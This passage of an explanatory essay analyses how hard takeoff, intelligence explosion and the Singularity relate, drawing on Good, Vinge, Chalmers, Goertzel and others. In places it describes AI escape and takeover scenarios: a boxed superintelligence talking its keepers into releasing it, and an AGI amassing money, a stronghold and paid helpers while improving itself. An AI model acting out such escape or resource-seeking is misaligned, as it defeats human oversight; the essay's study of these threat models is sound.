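# Hard takeoff and the Singularity hypothesis: how the two claims are related and what each requires

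## What do the Singularity, an intelligence explosion and a hard takeoff each mean?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to follow. An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones, until they are far above human level. A hard takeoff is the most abrupt form of intelligence explosion, in which a single AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. The system is usually an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has the broad range of human intellectual abilities, and it ends up as a superintelligence, which far exceeds the most capable human in nearly all fields. Writers have often used the three terms interchangeably, partly because of how the ideas developed.

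### From Good to Kurzweil

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

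The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in a step that Good left unstated. A machine more intelligent than any human will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, that machine can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, as long as each machine does what it is capable of doing. The argument doesn't specify how long a generation takes, or whether the process happens inside one computer or across a whole industry.

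The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who also taught mathematics, used the word in a 1983 opinion article and then in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In the essay he predicted the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks, together with their users, might "wake up"; people might merge closely enough with their machines to count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain.

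Vinge compared the change that would follow superhuman intelligence to the step from animals to people. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and humans, and they would also create even more intelligent minds, on a shorter time scale. Vinge called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He thought von Neumann's remark concerned ordinary progress, whereas he saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would only get more technical wealth than it ever properly absorbed.

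Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, reached a far larger public in 2005 with the book *The Singularity Is Near*. His argument starts from the exponential improvement of computing, gene sequencing and other technologies, where each generation of tools helps to build the next. He expected human-level AI by about 2030. According to an entry on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI, he dates the Singularity itself to 2045.

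### One word with several meanings

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and remarked that Vinge's essay alone mixes several. One of the nine, an inflexion point at which progress is at its fastest and starts to slow down, is close to the opposite of the popular picture. Sandberg thought most of the others fall into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described these groups as rival schools in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he founded. He gave each school a core claim and a stronger one.

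- **Accelerating change**, the school of Kurzweil. Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form, the curves are smooth enough for forecasters to date particular inventions, including AI.
- **The event horizon**, the school of Vinge. People have been the most intelligent beings on Earth for a hundred thousand years, and a world that contains something more intelligent will differ in kind from this one. In the strong form it is wholly unpredictable, since working out what a superhuman mind will do takes a mind at least as good. Nobody could have said where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing at Deep Blue's level.
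- **The intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, and once technology can raise intelligence the loop closes. In the strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the rise to superintelligence is rapid.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event horizon claim implies that no such description is possible, and the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that progress will have stopped following Moore's law long before 2099.

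Chalmers instead sorted the uses of "singularity" by strength. In a loose sense, it covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a moderate sense, it means Good's intelligence explosion, whatever its speed. Chalmers regards this sense as the core one and adopts it. In a very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite.

The strict sense has an actual argument behind it, the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are AI programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

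2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each new generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level in the same period. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinite version, but he thinks the process could still raise both speed and intelligence far beyond the human range. Sandberg regretted that the name "Singularity" has led some critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, when hardly anyone defends the infinite version.

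A mind's speed and its intelligence could each grow without the other. Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives a more general template. Following a 2012 collection of essays by Amnon Eden and others, it divides every singularity hypothesis into three components: a quantity, a claim that the quantity's growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. People who believe in the Singularity can therefore disagree about what will grow and what the discontinuity will be. Thorstad criticizes the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems, and the discontinuity comes when systems orders of magnitude more intelligent than people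 control humanity's future. For Kurzweil's school, the quantity is technological capability in general. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart, Pearce and colleagues, 2012) describes a scenario in which artificial minds play little part and people enhance their own intelligence until they become a posthuman race.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel offered a definition broad enough to cover most of these. *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis* (Goertzel, 2011) describes the Singularity as an interval in which practically important, broad-based technological change happens so fast that the individual human mind can no longer follow it "even generally and qualitatively". Goertzel wrote that it will arrive around 2040 to 2060 if current trends continue. His definition includes neither AI nor self-improvement. Nobody today follows all of technology in detail, but Goertzel's Singularity begins only when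 people can no longer follow even the outline. Reserving "Singularity" for this broad sense leaves "intelligence explosion" free to name Good's process.

The broad sense also best fits some recent announcements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description matches Kurzweil's accelerating change and does not imply that a machine has escaped its makers' control. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year.

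"Intelligence explosion" has kept a steadier meaning, although authors differ on how intelligent the machines must become. Chalmers puts superintelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, instead compare the machines with all of biological humanity, and require the transition from human-comparable AI to be "fairly rapid". Current researchers also classify explosions by what drives them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a software explosion, in which AI-made improvements to software are enough to keep progress accelerating. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion needs it to improve chip production as well. Any of the three could in principle involve many companies and many AI systems at once.

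### Hard takeoff: how fast, and in how many systems

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer use the word "singularity" much, according to the introductory website AISafety.info. They talk instead about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff can be fast or slow. It can also be local (in one system or a small group) or global (across the whole economy). Sandberg noted in 2009 that any singularity might vary in both ways.

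A hard takeoff is fast and local. In the blog post *Semihard Takeoff*, Goertzel (2014) imagines an AGI that goes from harmless, less-than-human intelligence to superhuman intelligence in five minutes or some similarly short time. It might do so by repeatedly rewriting its own code, learning each time how to rewrite it better, or by taking over additional hardware. Yudkowsky calls this "FOOM". The survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* emphasizes locality, meaning that a single intelligence quickly outgrows the world's ability to control it, rather than a whole population of AI systems advancing together.

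The views of Robin Hanson, an economist and Yudkowsky's main opponent in a long debate about FOOM, show why the definition needs both parts. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in months. But he expects many projects to share in the growth, with none far ahead of the rest, so it would not be a hard takeoff despite its speed.

It is less settled whether a hard takeoff requires self-improvement. In the strict sense, a hard takeoff is a kind of intelligence explosion, so the system must use its own gains to make further gains. AISafety.info uses the term more loosely, for any sudden transition to superintelligence. It reports that Yudkowsky himself now thinks ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce large enough leaps before self-improvement gets going.

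The usual reference for takeoff speed is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measures the time from the first machine of roughly human-level intelligence to a machine whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of contemporary humanity combined. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These ranges correspond to how much time governments and other institutions would have to respond. The endpoint is slightly ambiguous, because "contemporary humanity" could mean the humanity of 2014 or a humanity that is itself using steadily improving AI. If rivals keep pace, a system might vastly exceed the humanity of 2014 but never the AI-assisted humanity of its own time.

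Other authors use different time limits. The LessWrong entry on takeoff defines a hard takeoff as one lasting minutes to months and a soft takeoff as one lasting years or decades. A three-month takeoff is therefore hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's. In the strict sense, a hard takeoff takes only minutes to days.

Goertzel proposed the term "semihard takeoff" for a case between hard and soft takeoff, in which an AGI takes a few years to go from slightly below human level to massively above it, and people and institutions take part in the process. In his example, an AGI makes a fortune on the financial markets, acquires a stronghold in a small country, and pays people there to carry out its instructions while it researches its own improvement. One system still pulls ahead, but slowly enough for the rest of the world to watch. On Bostrom's scale, this is a moderate takeoff.

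The phrase "fast takeoff" needs the most care, because many writers use it to mean speed alone. Neither Bostrom's bands nor the definition given by the AI researcher Paul Christiano specifies the number of systems. Christiano defines takeoff by world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. World output has never doubled in four years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be a drastic event, and he considers an intelligence explosion very likely. In the discussion of *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, one participant takes the key concept to be the time between the first AI useful enough to transform the world and the first that is generally superhuman. An argument that this time will be short supports a fast takeoff in that sense,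 but it doesn't establish whether one system or many will become superhuman.

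## Is a hard takeoff a special case of the Singularity?

The answer depends on what "Singularity" means. If it is another name for an intelligence explosion, every hard takeoff in the strict sense is a Singularity by definition. If it is a period of technological change too fast for people to follow, a hard takeoff causes one only if the new superintelligence soon changes the outside world too.

A special case is one of the ways a general claim can come true. For example, a frost in May is a special case of a frost in spring. Showing that there was no frost all spring also rules out one in May, but showing that there was none in May doesn't rule out a frost in March or April.

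### If "Singularity" means an intelligence explosion

*Semihard Takeoff*, by Goertzel, calls a hard takeoff "a special case of the general notion of an Intelligence Explosion", one that is "really really fast". LessWrong's *intelligence explosion* similarly describes a hard takeoff as the strong version of the idea, in which progress starts to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

Chalmers's argument for the Singularity, which builds on Good's, does not require a rise as fast as a hard takeoff. Chalmers says that AI more intelligent than any human will follow "soon after" human-level AI, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. He takes "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable and notes that some people would say days for the last step. The argument has the same form whichever limit one picks. A believer in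 a hard takeoff has to defend the shortest limit and also show that the rise will happen inside one system.

Goertzel thinks an intelligence explosion is probable but the special case of a five-minute takeoff is unlikely, because someone watching a less-than-human AGI would probably notice if it ordered a lot of new hardware or used its memory and network connection in strange ways. This is a reason to doubt a rise that is over before anyone can react, but not an explosion that takes several years in full view, with people helping.

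The looser use of "hard takeoff", which does not require self-improvement, complicates this. AISafety.info describes the "sharp left turn", the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's name for an event in which an AI system quickly learns to apply its abilities in many new domains. Human intelligence similarly turned out to work for physics and software engineering, which natural selection had never trained it for. If such a jump took a system from human level to superintelligence in a day, AISafety.info could call it a hard takeoff, but it would not be an intelligence explosion, because no machine would have designed a better one. So the relation holds by definition only for a hard takeoff in the strict sense.

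### If "Singularity" means change too fast to follow

Goertzel's broad definition of the Singularity requires technological change that is practically important and spread across many fields. A hard takeoff is a change in an AI system. To infer a Singularity from a hard takeoff, we also need the **impact premise**, the assumption that the gain in machine intelligence will soon lead to rapid technological change in the world at large.

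In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) points out that takeoff speed is the rate at which the AI's intelligence changes, not the rate at which people see their surroundings change. Sarma attributes the confusion between the two partly to the word "explosion". People who hear it, or the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, imagine massive disruption all around them. But if an AGI rises from human level to superintelligence in one day, that is a hard takeoff, even if the system then needs ten years to get its first factory built.

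Other writers define takeoff by changes in the world. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* roughly equates an AI takeoff with "the dynamics of the world associated with the development of powerful artificial intelligence". Christiano's test, which compares doublings of world economic output, also measures changes outside the AI. Under such definitions, a takeoff must affect the wider world, so the impact premise is true by definition. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is overrated as a measure of takeoff and that AI might take over before growth accelerates. Christiano's test wouldn't detect such a fast rise until it was too late to matter. Sarma's usage avoids this problem and separates two claims that need different evidence.

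The clearest case of a hard takeoff without a broad Singularity is one that happens in isolation. Chalmers discusses a "leakproof singularity", in which researchers build AI systems inside a computer simulation designed so that nothing done inside it can affect the outside world. The systems then create more intelligent successors. If one of them improved itself to superintelligence in an afternoon and the barrier held, there would have been an intelligence explosion and a hard takeoff, but factories, hospitals and laboratories in the outside world would still work as they did before.

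In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) describes how something similar might look to those outside. He imagines an "inward" explosion, in which a society of software minds turns a fixed amount of matter into more and more efficient computers. At first, people outside could record what happens and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later they could measure only coarse statistical properties. Eventually the process would resemble a black hole seen from a safe distance. Hutter doubts that anyone watching would still connect it with intelligence, partly because the minds inside have good reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. An "outward" explosion instead converts more and more matter into computers, so people have to compete with it for resources or flee.

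The inward explosion meets only part of Goertzel's definition. Technology inside the computer is changing too fast for a human mind to follow, but the definition also requires the change to have practical importance for people outside, and it has none.

Neither author gives much reason to expect this. Chalmers calls a truly leakproof singularity impossible, or at least pointless. Even observing the system lets information out, and an AI that has no effect on people is useless to them. A superintelligence that knew something about human psychology could work out what to say to get itself released, and the cures and riches it could promise would tempt its keepers anyway. Chalmers adds that it would also be difficult to keep information about humans from the system, since it could infer things from quirks in the design of its world.

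Isolation may also prevent the takeoff. A sealed system can't acquire more hardware, and Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible even if the algorithms keep improving. Chalmers likewise expects self-amplification in a virtual world to run into the limits of the computer running it. The isolated superintelligence is therefore useful mainly as a logical counterexample, which shows that the impact premise is a separate assumption but doesn't cast doubt on it.

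### More realistic ways for the impact premise to fail

The AI might turn out to have the wrong abilities. Chalmers shows this by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". Some capacity, such as programming ability, amplifies itself, since better programmers can create still better programmers. Other capacities, such as doing science or making peace, will grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with the first, so an AI could become an excellent programmer and remain a mediocre chemist. Chalmers points out that an indirect connection would be enough. If better programmers can build better chemists, ability in chemistry will grow explosively too. He regards the strength of these correlations as an open question, but suspects that enough of them hold to make the explosion interesting.

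A superintelligence might also choose to hold back. Sarma argues that if the first self-improving systems have the right values and keep them, a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, because a more intelligent AI will bring more knowledge and skill to whatever it does. Such a system could still transform every industry within a year, but it could also decide to introduce its inventions at a pace people can follow, in which case the hard takeoff would not lead to a Singularity in the broad sense.

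The opposite view of disruption is more common. In the slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be beyond any rational planning. He was much more hopeful about a soft takeoff. The disagreement depends on whether the designers get the system right before it takes off. Sarma assumes they do, and grants that a soft takeoff may give people a chance to intervene if they don't. Since no one can yet guarantee that the designers will succeed, Vinge's worry seems the better guide to planning, but Sarma's logical point doesn't depend on their success.

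Finally, the world may be slow to use what AI offers. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers a future with very strong AI tools that don't make everybody rich, for example because governments keep AI from bringing innovations to housing or medicine. According to *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, differences over this kind of delay may explain much of the remaining disagreement about how imminent the risk from AI is. Even people who are fairly sceptical of the risk now often expect AGI within five or ten years, or think it is already here. The post suggests that many of them also expect AI to take very long to transform the real world, and describes them as believers in a very slow takeoff. In Sarma's terms, they doubt the impact premise, and they could consistently expect the AI itself to improve very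 fast.

People disagree about what evidence would settle the impact premise. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the debate over whether AGI will transform society is more a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change than a disagreement about the technology. If this is right, a new AI system's test scores will do little to settle the premise, and the history of earlier technologies will matter more. People who expect AGI to transform society often hold that view independently of any view on the speed of takeoff. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser, who ran an AI safety institute, and Goertzel, who ran an AGI company, agree at the start that AGI will completely transform things "after a slow or hard takeoff".

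### A Singularity without a hard takeoff

On both readings, a Singularity need not involve a hard takeoff. The best example is in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore and Goertzel. They write 1H for human-level general intelligence and ask how an AGI might get from there to 100H or 1,000H. They measure the time from when an AGI good enough to do AI research "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

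If a 1,000H AGI's advantage lay entirely in speed of thought, it could go from a high-school knowledge of physics to relativity within a day. A thousand years of new science and technology might come in one year, if physical experiments could keep up. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that even if the climb to this level took a century, it would still be "an explosion of sorts", because humans can currently create new minds only by having children, at 1H each.

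Some arithmetic shows how far this is from a hard takeoff. The climb from 1H to 1,000H takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If every doubling takes equally long, then:

- one doubling every ten years gives a climb of a century;
- one every five years gives fifty years;
- one every two months gives twenty months;
- for a climb of a single day, the AI must double its intelligence about every two hours and twenty-four minutes.

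The doubling time need not stay constant, and an explosion may well speed up as it goes. Loosemore and Goertzel compare the two middle figures, five years and two months, for the first doubling. Five years might be realistic if the first AGI needs a rare and expensive supercomputer whose owners move slowly, and two months if it runs on open-source software and ordinary hardware. Governments and companies would have time to adapt in the first case and much less in the second. Yet Loosemore and Goertzel consider the difference in the underlying process fairly minor. Even a steady doubling every two months is too slow for a hard takeoff in the strict sense.

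The century-long climb would also bring a Singularity in the broad sense, if the world uses what the machines invent. People might keep up with developments in the early decades, but they could hardly do so once a thousand years' worth of inventions arrived every year.

One objection is that a definition allowing this much time makes the claim trivial. Robin Hanson objected similarly to Chalmers's conclusion, which he found too weak to be significant. Average intelligence test scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture develops too, so people might eventually reach superintelligence without any AI. In his 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers answers that Hanson ignores the time limit. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might take humanity beyond today's most intelligent people, but not nearly as far beyond them as they are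 beyond mice. Loosemore and Goertzel's century is longer than Chalmers's "within decades", but it fits within the centuries he allows for the argument as a whole. A claim about a thousandfold rise in a hundred years is not trivial.

The science fiction writer William Hertling also leaves out the intelligence explosion. He imagines a soft takeoff that goes from a single AGI to a civilization of them in twenty years, all thinking faster than humans. Even if they never design more intelligent successors, he expects their speed, numbers and different motivations to create an unknowable future that is probably out of human control, and he calls that "very much a singularity". Whether it meets Goertzel's definition depends on how much new technology the AGIs produce, but a civilization of fast-thinking engineers could plausibly produce a great deal.

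The table sorts five scenarios by which of the three claims each would make true.

| Scenario | Intelligence explosion | Hard takeoff (strict sense) | Singularity (broad sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AGI improves itself to superintelligence in a day and remakes industry within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One AGI does the same in a sealed simulation, and nothing gets out | Yes | Yes | No |
| AGIs climb from 1H to 1,000H over a century, and the world uses their inventions | Yes | No | Yes, towards the end |
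| AGIs spread for twenty years and invent at great speed, but never design more intelligent successors | No | No | Yes |
| Human engineers build very strong AI tools, but governments keep them out of most industries | No | No | No |

Every row with a "yes" in the hard takeoff column also has one in the intelligence explosion column. The last two columns overlap, but neither contains the other. A hard takeoff is therefore a special case of the broad Singularity only if the impact premise also holds.

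### What an objection to one claim does to the other

A special case can't be more probable than the general claim. Anyone who gives a hard takeoff a 10% chance must give an intelligence explosion at least 10%. A hard takeoff counts as a Singularity in the broad sense only if it quickly transforms technology. If a hard takeoff has a 10% chance of happening, and an 80% chance of quickly transforming technology if it does, then the broad Singularity has a probability of at least 8%.

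Refuting hard takeoff would not refute the Singularity. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* calls hard takeoff one of the main ideas supporting the intelligence explosion hypothesis, but the hypothesis does not depend on it. A proof that no AI can rise from human level to superintelligence within days would not rule out the third and fourth scenarios in the table. Refuting the Singularity requires ruling out every route to it, which would also rule out any hard takeoff with an impact.

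Blocking every route would be hard, because Vinge's routes include intelligent networks and improved human brains as well as AI. In his 2005 slides he suggested a law that might prevent the Singularity, under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Making a computer a million times as powerful would then help only twice as much as making it a thousand times as powerful. This would hinder every route that depends on software, but biologists might still find a way to improve the human brain. Vinge considered the Singularity the most likely future short of a catastrophe.

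An objection can also weaken the general claim and miss the special case entirely. This sounds paradoxical, but it follows from the fact that the general claim is true if any one route succeeds. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that a hard takeoff with an impact has a probability of 10%, that all other routes to the Singularity together have 30%, and that at most one of them will happen. The Singularity then has a probability of

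10% + 30% = 40%.

Now suppose that somebody finds a good objection to the other routes, which cuts their probability from 30% to 10%. The total falls to

10% + 10% = 20%.

The Singularity is now half as probable as before, but the probability of a hard takeoff is unchanged, so hard takeoffs now account for half of the Singularity's probability instead of a quarter. Human inertia might have this effect if slow institutions can hold up a change that takes decades but not one that takes an afternoon.

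The calculation assumes that the 20 points lost by the other routes all go to futures without a Singularity. That is right if the objection is that gradual progress would stall. If the objection is that some of the gradual futures were never possible, all the remaining possibilities should grow in proportion. The probability of a hard takeoff then rises to 12.5% (10 of the remaining 80 points), as does that of the other routes combined. The total is 25%, and a hard takeoff still accounts for half of it.

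For planning purposes, doubts about gradual change are not necessarily reassuring. Someone persuaded by the objection should think a Singularity less likely than before, but should also think that, if one comes, it is twice as likely to be the abrupt kind Vinge feared.

Chalmers's reply to his critics contains a real example of the same structure. He had given two arguments that human-level AI is possible within centuries. One was that engineers could emulate a brain, and the other was that artificial evolution could produce intelligence as natural evolution did. Critics raised enough doubts about the evolution argument that he gave it a secondary role, but he kept the premise because one sound argument is enough to support it.

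He had also hoped that his numbered premises would force sceptics to say which one they reject. By his count, seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with the arguments in detail. Unless sceptics say which premise they reject, it is hard to tell how much their objections rule out. Thorstad, for example, criticises the growth assumptions behind self-improving AI. If his criticism were strong enough to rule out an intelligence explosion of any speed, it would also rule out a hard takeoff in the strict sense. In the invented example, that would remove the hard takeoff's 10% and whatever part of the other 30% depends on machines designing better machines, but it would not reduce the share given to a future like Hertling's.

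## Which premises does each claim need?

In 2010, Chalmers published the fullest argument for an intelligence explosion, which breaks Good's reasoning into separate steps. The argument for a hard takeoff needs most of those steps and several more.

### Chalmers's argument step by step

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his name for superintelligence. He then gives three premises:

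1. **Equivalence premise:** people will build AI before long.
2. **Extension premise:** once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. **Amplification premise:** once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises are true, there will be superintelligence within a few centuries, because "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research. Chalmers doesn't define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

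Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a simulation that behaves like an intelligent person counts as AI. The philosopher John Searle would object that the simulation might not understand anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it has a mind.

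Other critics doubt that the simulation would even behave intelligently. Awret's *Introduction* (2012), which opens a journal issue on Chalmers's article, reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thinks the brain does not work by computation, and that Francis Heylighen considers it inseparable from its environment. Chalmers replies that engineers could simulate the environment too, or give the AI a body, though he concedes this may take more computing power.

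The extension premise relies on what Chalmers calls an **extendible method**, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point, a more accurate emulation of someone's brain has the same intelligence as the original. Emulated brains could still help indirectly, by working on faster hardware or in large groups, or by letting researchers experiment on them. Chalmers expects machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people can improve the algorithm or run the process for longer.

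The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that the extension premise needs only a small extension, from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems will then find new methods.

Another AI researcher, Toby Walsh, thinks the argument confuses being intelligent at a task with being able to improve that intelligence. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he illustrates this with Chalmers's remark that if machine learning produces AI, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" soon after. The example is badly chosen, because "we" are the human engineers, who have improved learning algorithms before. The objection is stronger against the amplification premise, which requires the machines to make the improvements themselves.

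### From one generation to the next

The argument for amplification is a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, human or machine, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose any system at least δ more intelligent than its creator can build one at least δ more intelligent than itself. AI₁ can then build AI₂, which can build AI₃, and so on. If each system builds its successor, enough steps of at least δ will reach any finite level of intelligence, including superintelligence.

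The crucial assumption is Chalmers's **proportionality thesis**, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. McDermott correctly pointed out that a series of ever smaller gains may converge on a limit. But a fixed proportional gain δ at each step rules out such a series, so McDermott needs a reason to think that the real gains would shrink. The most obvious reason is diminishing returns.

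A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks showed how much depends on this thesis. Because teachers also train teachers, a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, yet hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. AI designers can change the system that learns as well as what it is taught, and this may be the important difference. That needs a separate argument, because the form of Good's argument doesn't establish it.

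Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is slight. He argues that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet it seems to explain why Turing could design a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. One could restate the example in terms of design ability alone, but then the machines Turing designed would need some design ability too, and it isn't obvious that they had any.

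The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that if his argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgments of intelligence reasonably well.

Current measures of AI progress don't provide a natural scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two popular graphs. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and rises in a fairly straight line. The other shows "time horizons", which are based on how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person, and curves steeply upwards. The essay argues that the two graphs are essentially the same, with different vertical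 axes. If time horizons were the true scale, the step from Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before Opus 4.5.

So the shape of the curve on one of these graphs doesn't confirm or refute the proportionality thesis. Rescaling preserves the order of the models, which is enough for the weaker claim that each generation can build a better one. But that claim alone doesn't guarantee superintelligence, because the improvements might keep getting smaller.

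### The version without a single measure of intelligence

Chalmers's alternative argument, in which programming ability or something similar takes the place of intelligence, needs three assumptions:

- There is a capacity G that amplifies itself: systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G.
- We can create systems with more G than we have ourselves.
- G carries along some capacity H that we care about, such as scientific ability. A large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

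The formal version is short. Write G(x) for the amount of G that a system x has, and G′(x) for the largest amount of G in any system that x could create. Let AI₀ be us, let AI₁ be the best system we can create, and let δ now be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. Proportionality means that G′ grows by at least the same ratio as G. Therefore

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀) = δ × G(AI₁).

So AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, with at least δ times its own G. Repeating the step n times gives G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀).

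For example, if each generation is 10% better than the last, G will be more than a hundred times our own after 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107. H may grow more slowly. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, reaching it will take 73 generations. The proportionality thesis therefore has to hold only for a limited number of generations, and only for one type of AI system that can keep creating better systems of the same type.

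Since only G has to be high at the start, Chalmers notes that a system much less intelligent overall than a person could in principle start the process by improving itself. Its successors would then pass through AI and AI+ on the way to AI++. His theoretical example is the "Gödel machine", a self-improving program proposed by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, which nobody had built when Chalmers wrote. He considers humans the clearest example of a system that can start the process, and doubts that a less intelligent system could.

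Loosemore and Goertzel require more. Their "one absolute prerequisite" is an AGI intelligent enough to understand its own design. They argue that an AGI only good enough to run a household would not be enough, because until AGIs can work in an AI laboratory, progress will still depend on how fast and how deeply humans can think.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander went further, arguing that designing a system of greater than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thought. Chalmers doubts this, because engineers might copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory later, and machine learning or artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route very different from the human one. Human researchers already improve AI systems without a complete theory of human thought, and an AI that could do their job wouldn't need one either. Loosemore and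 Goertzel's prerequisite therefore seems reasonable if "understand" means roughly what it means for a good engineer.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Something can go wrong with each part.

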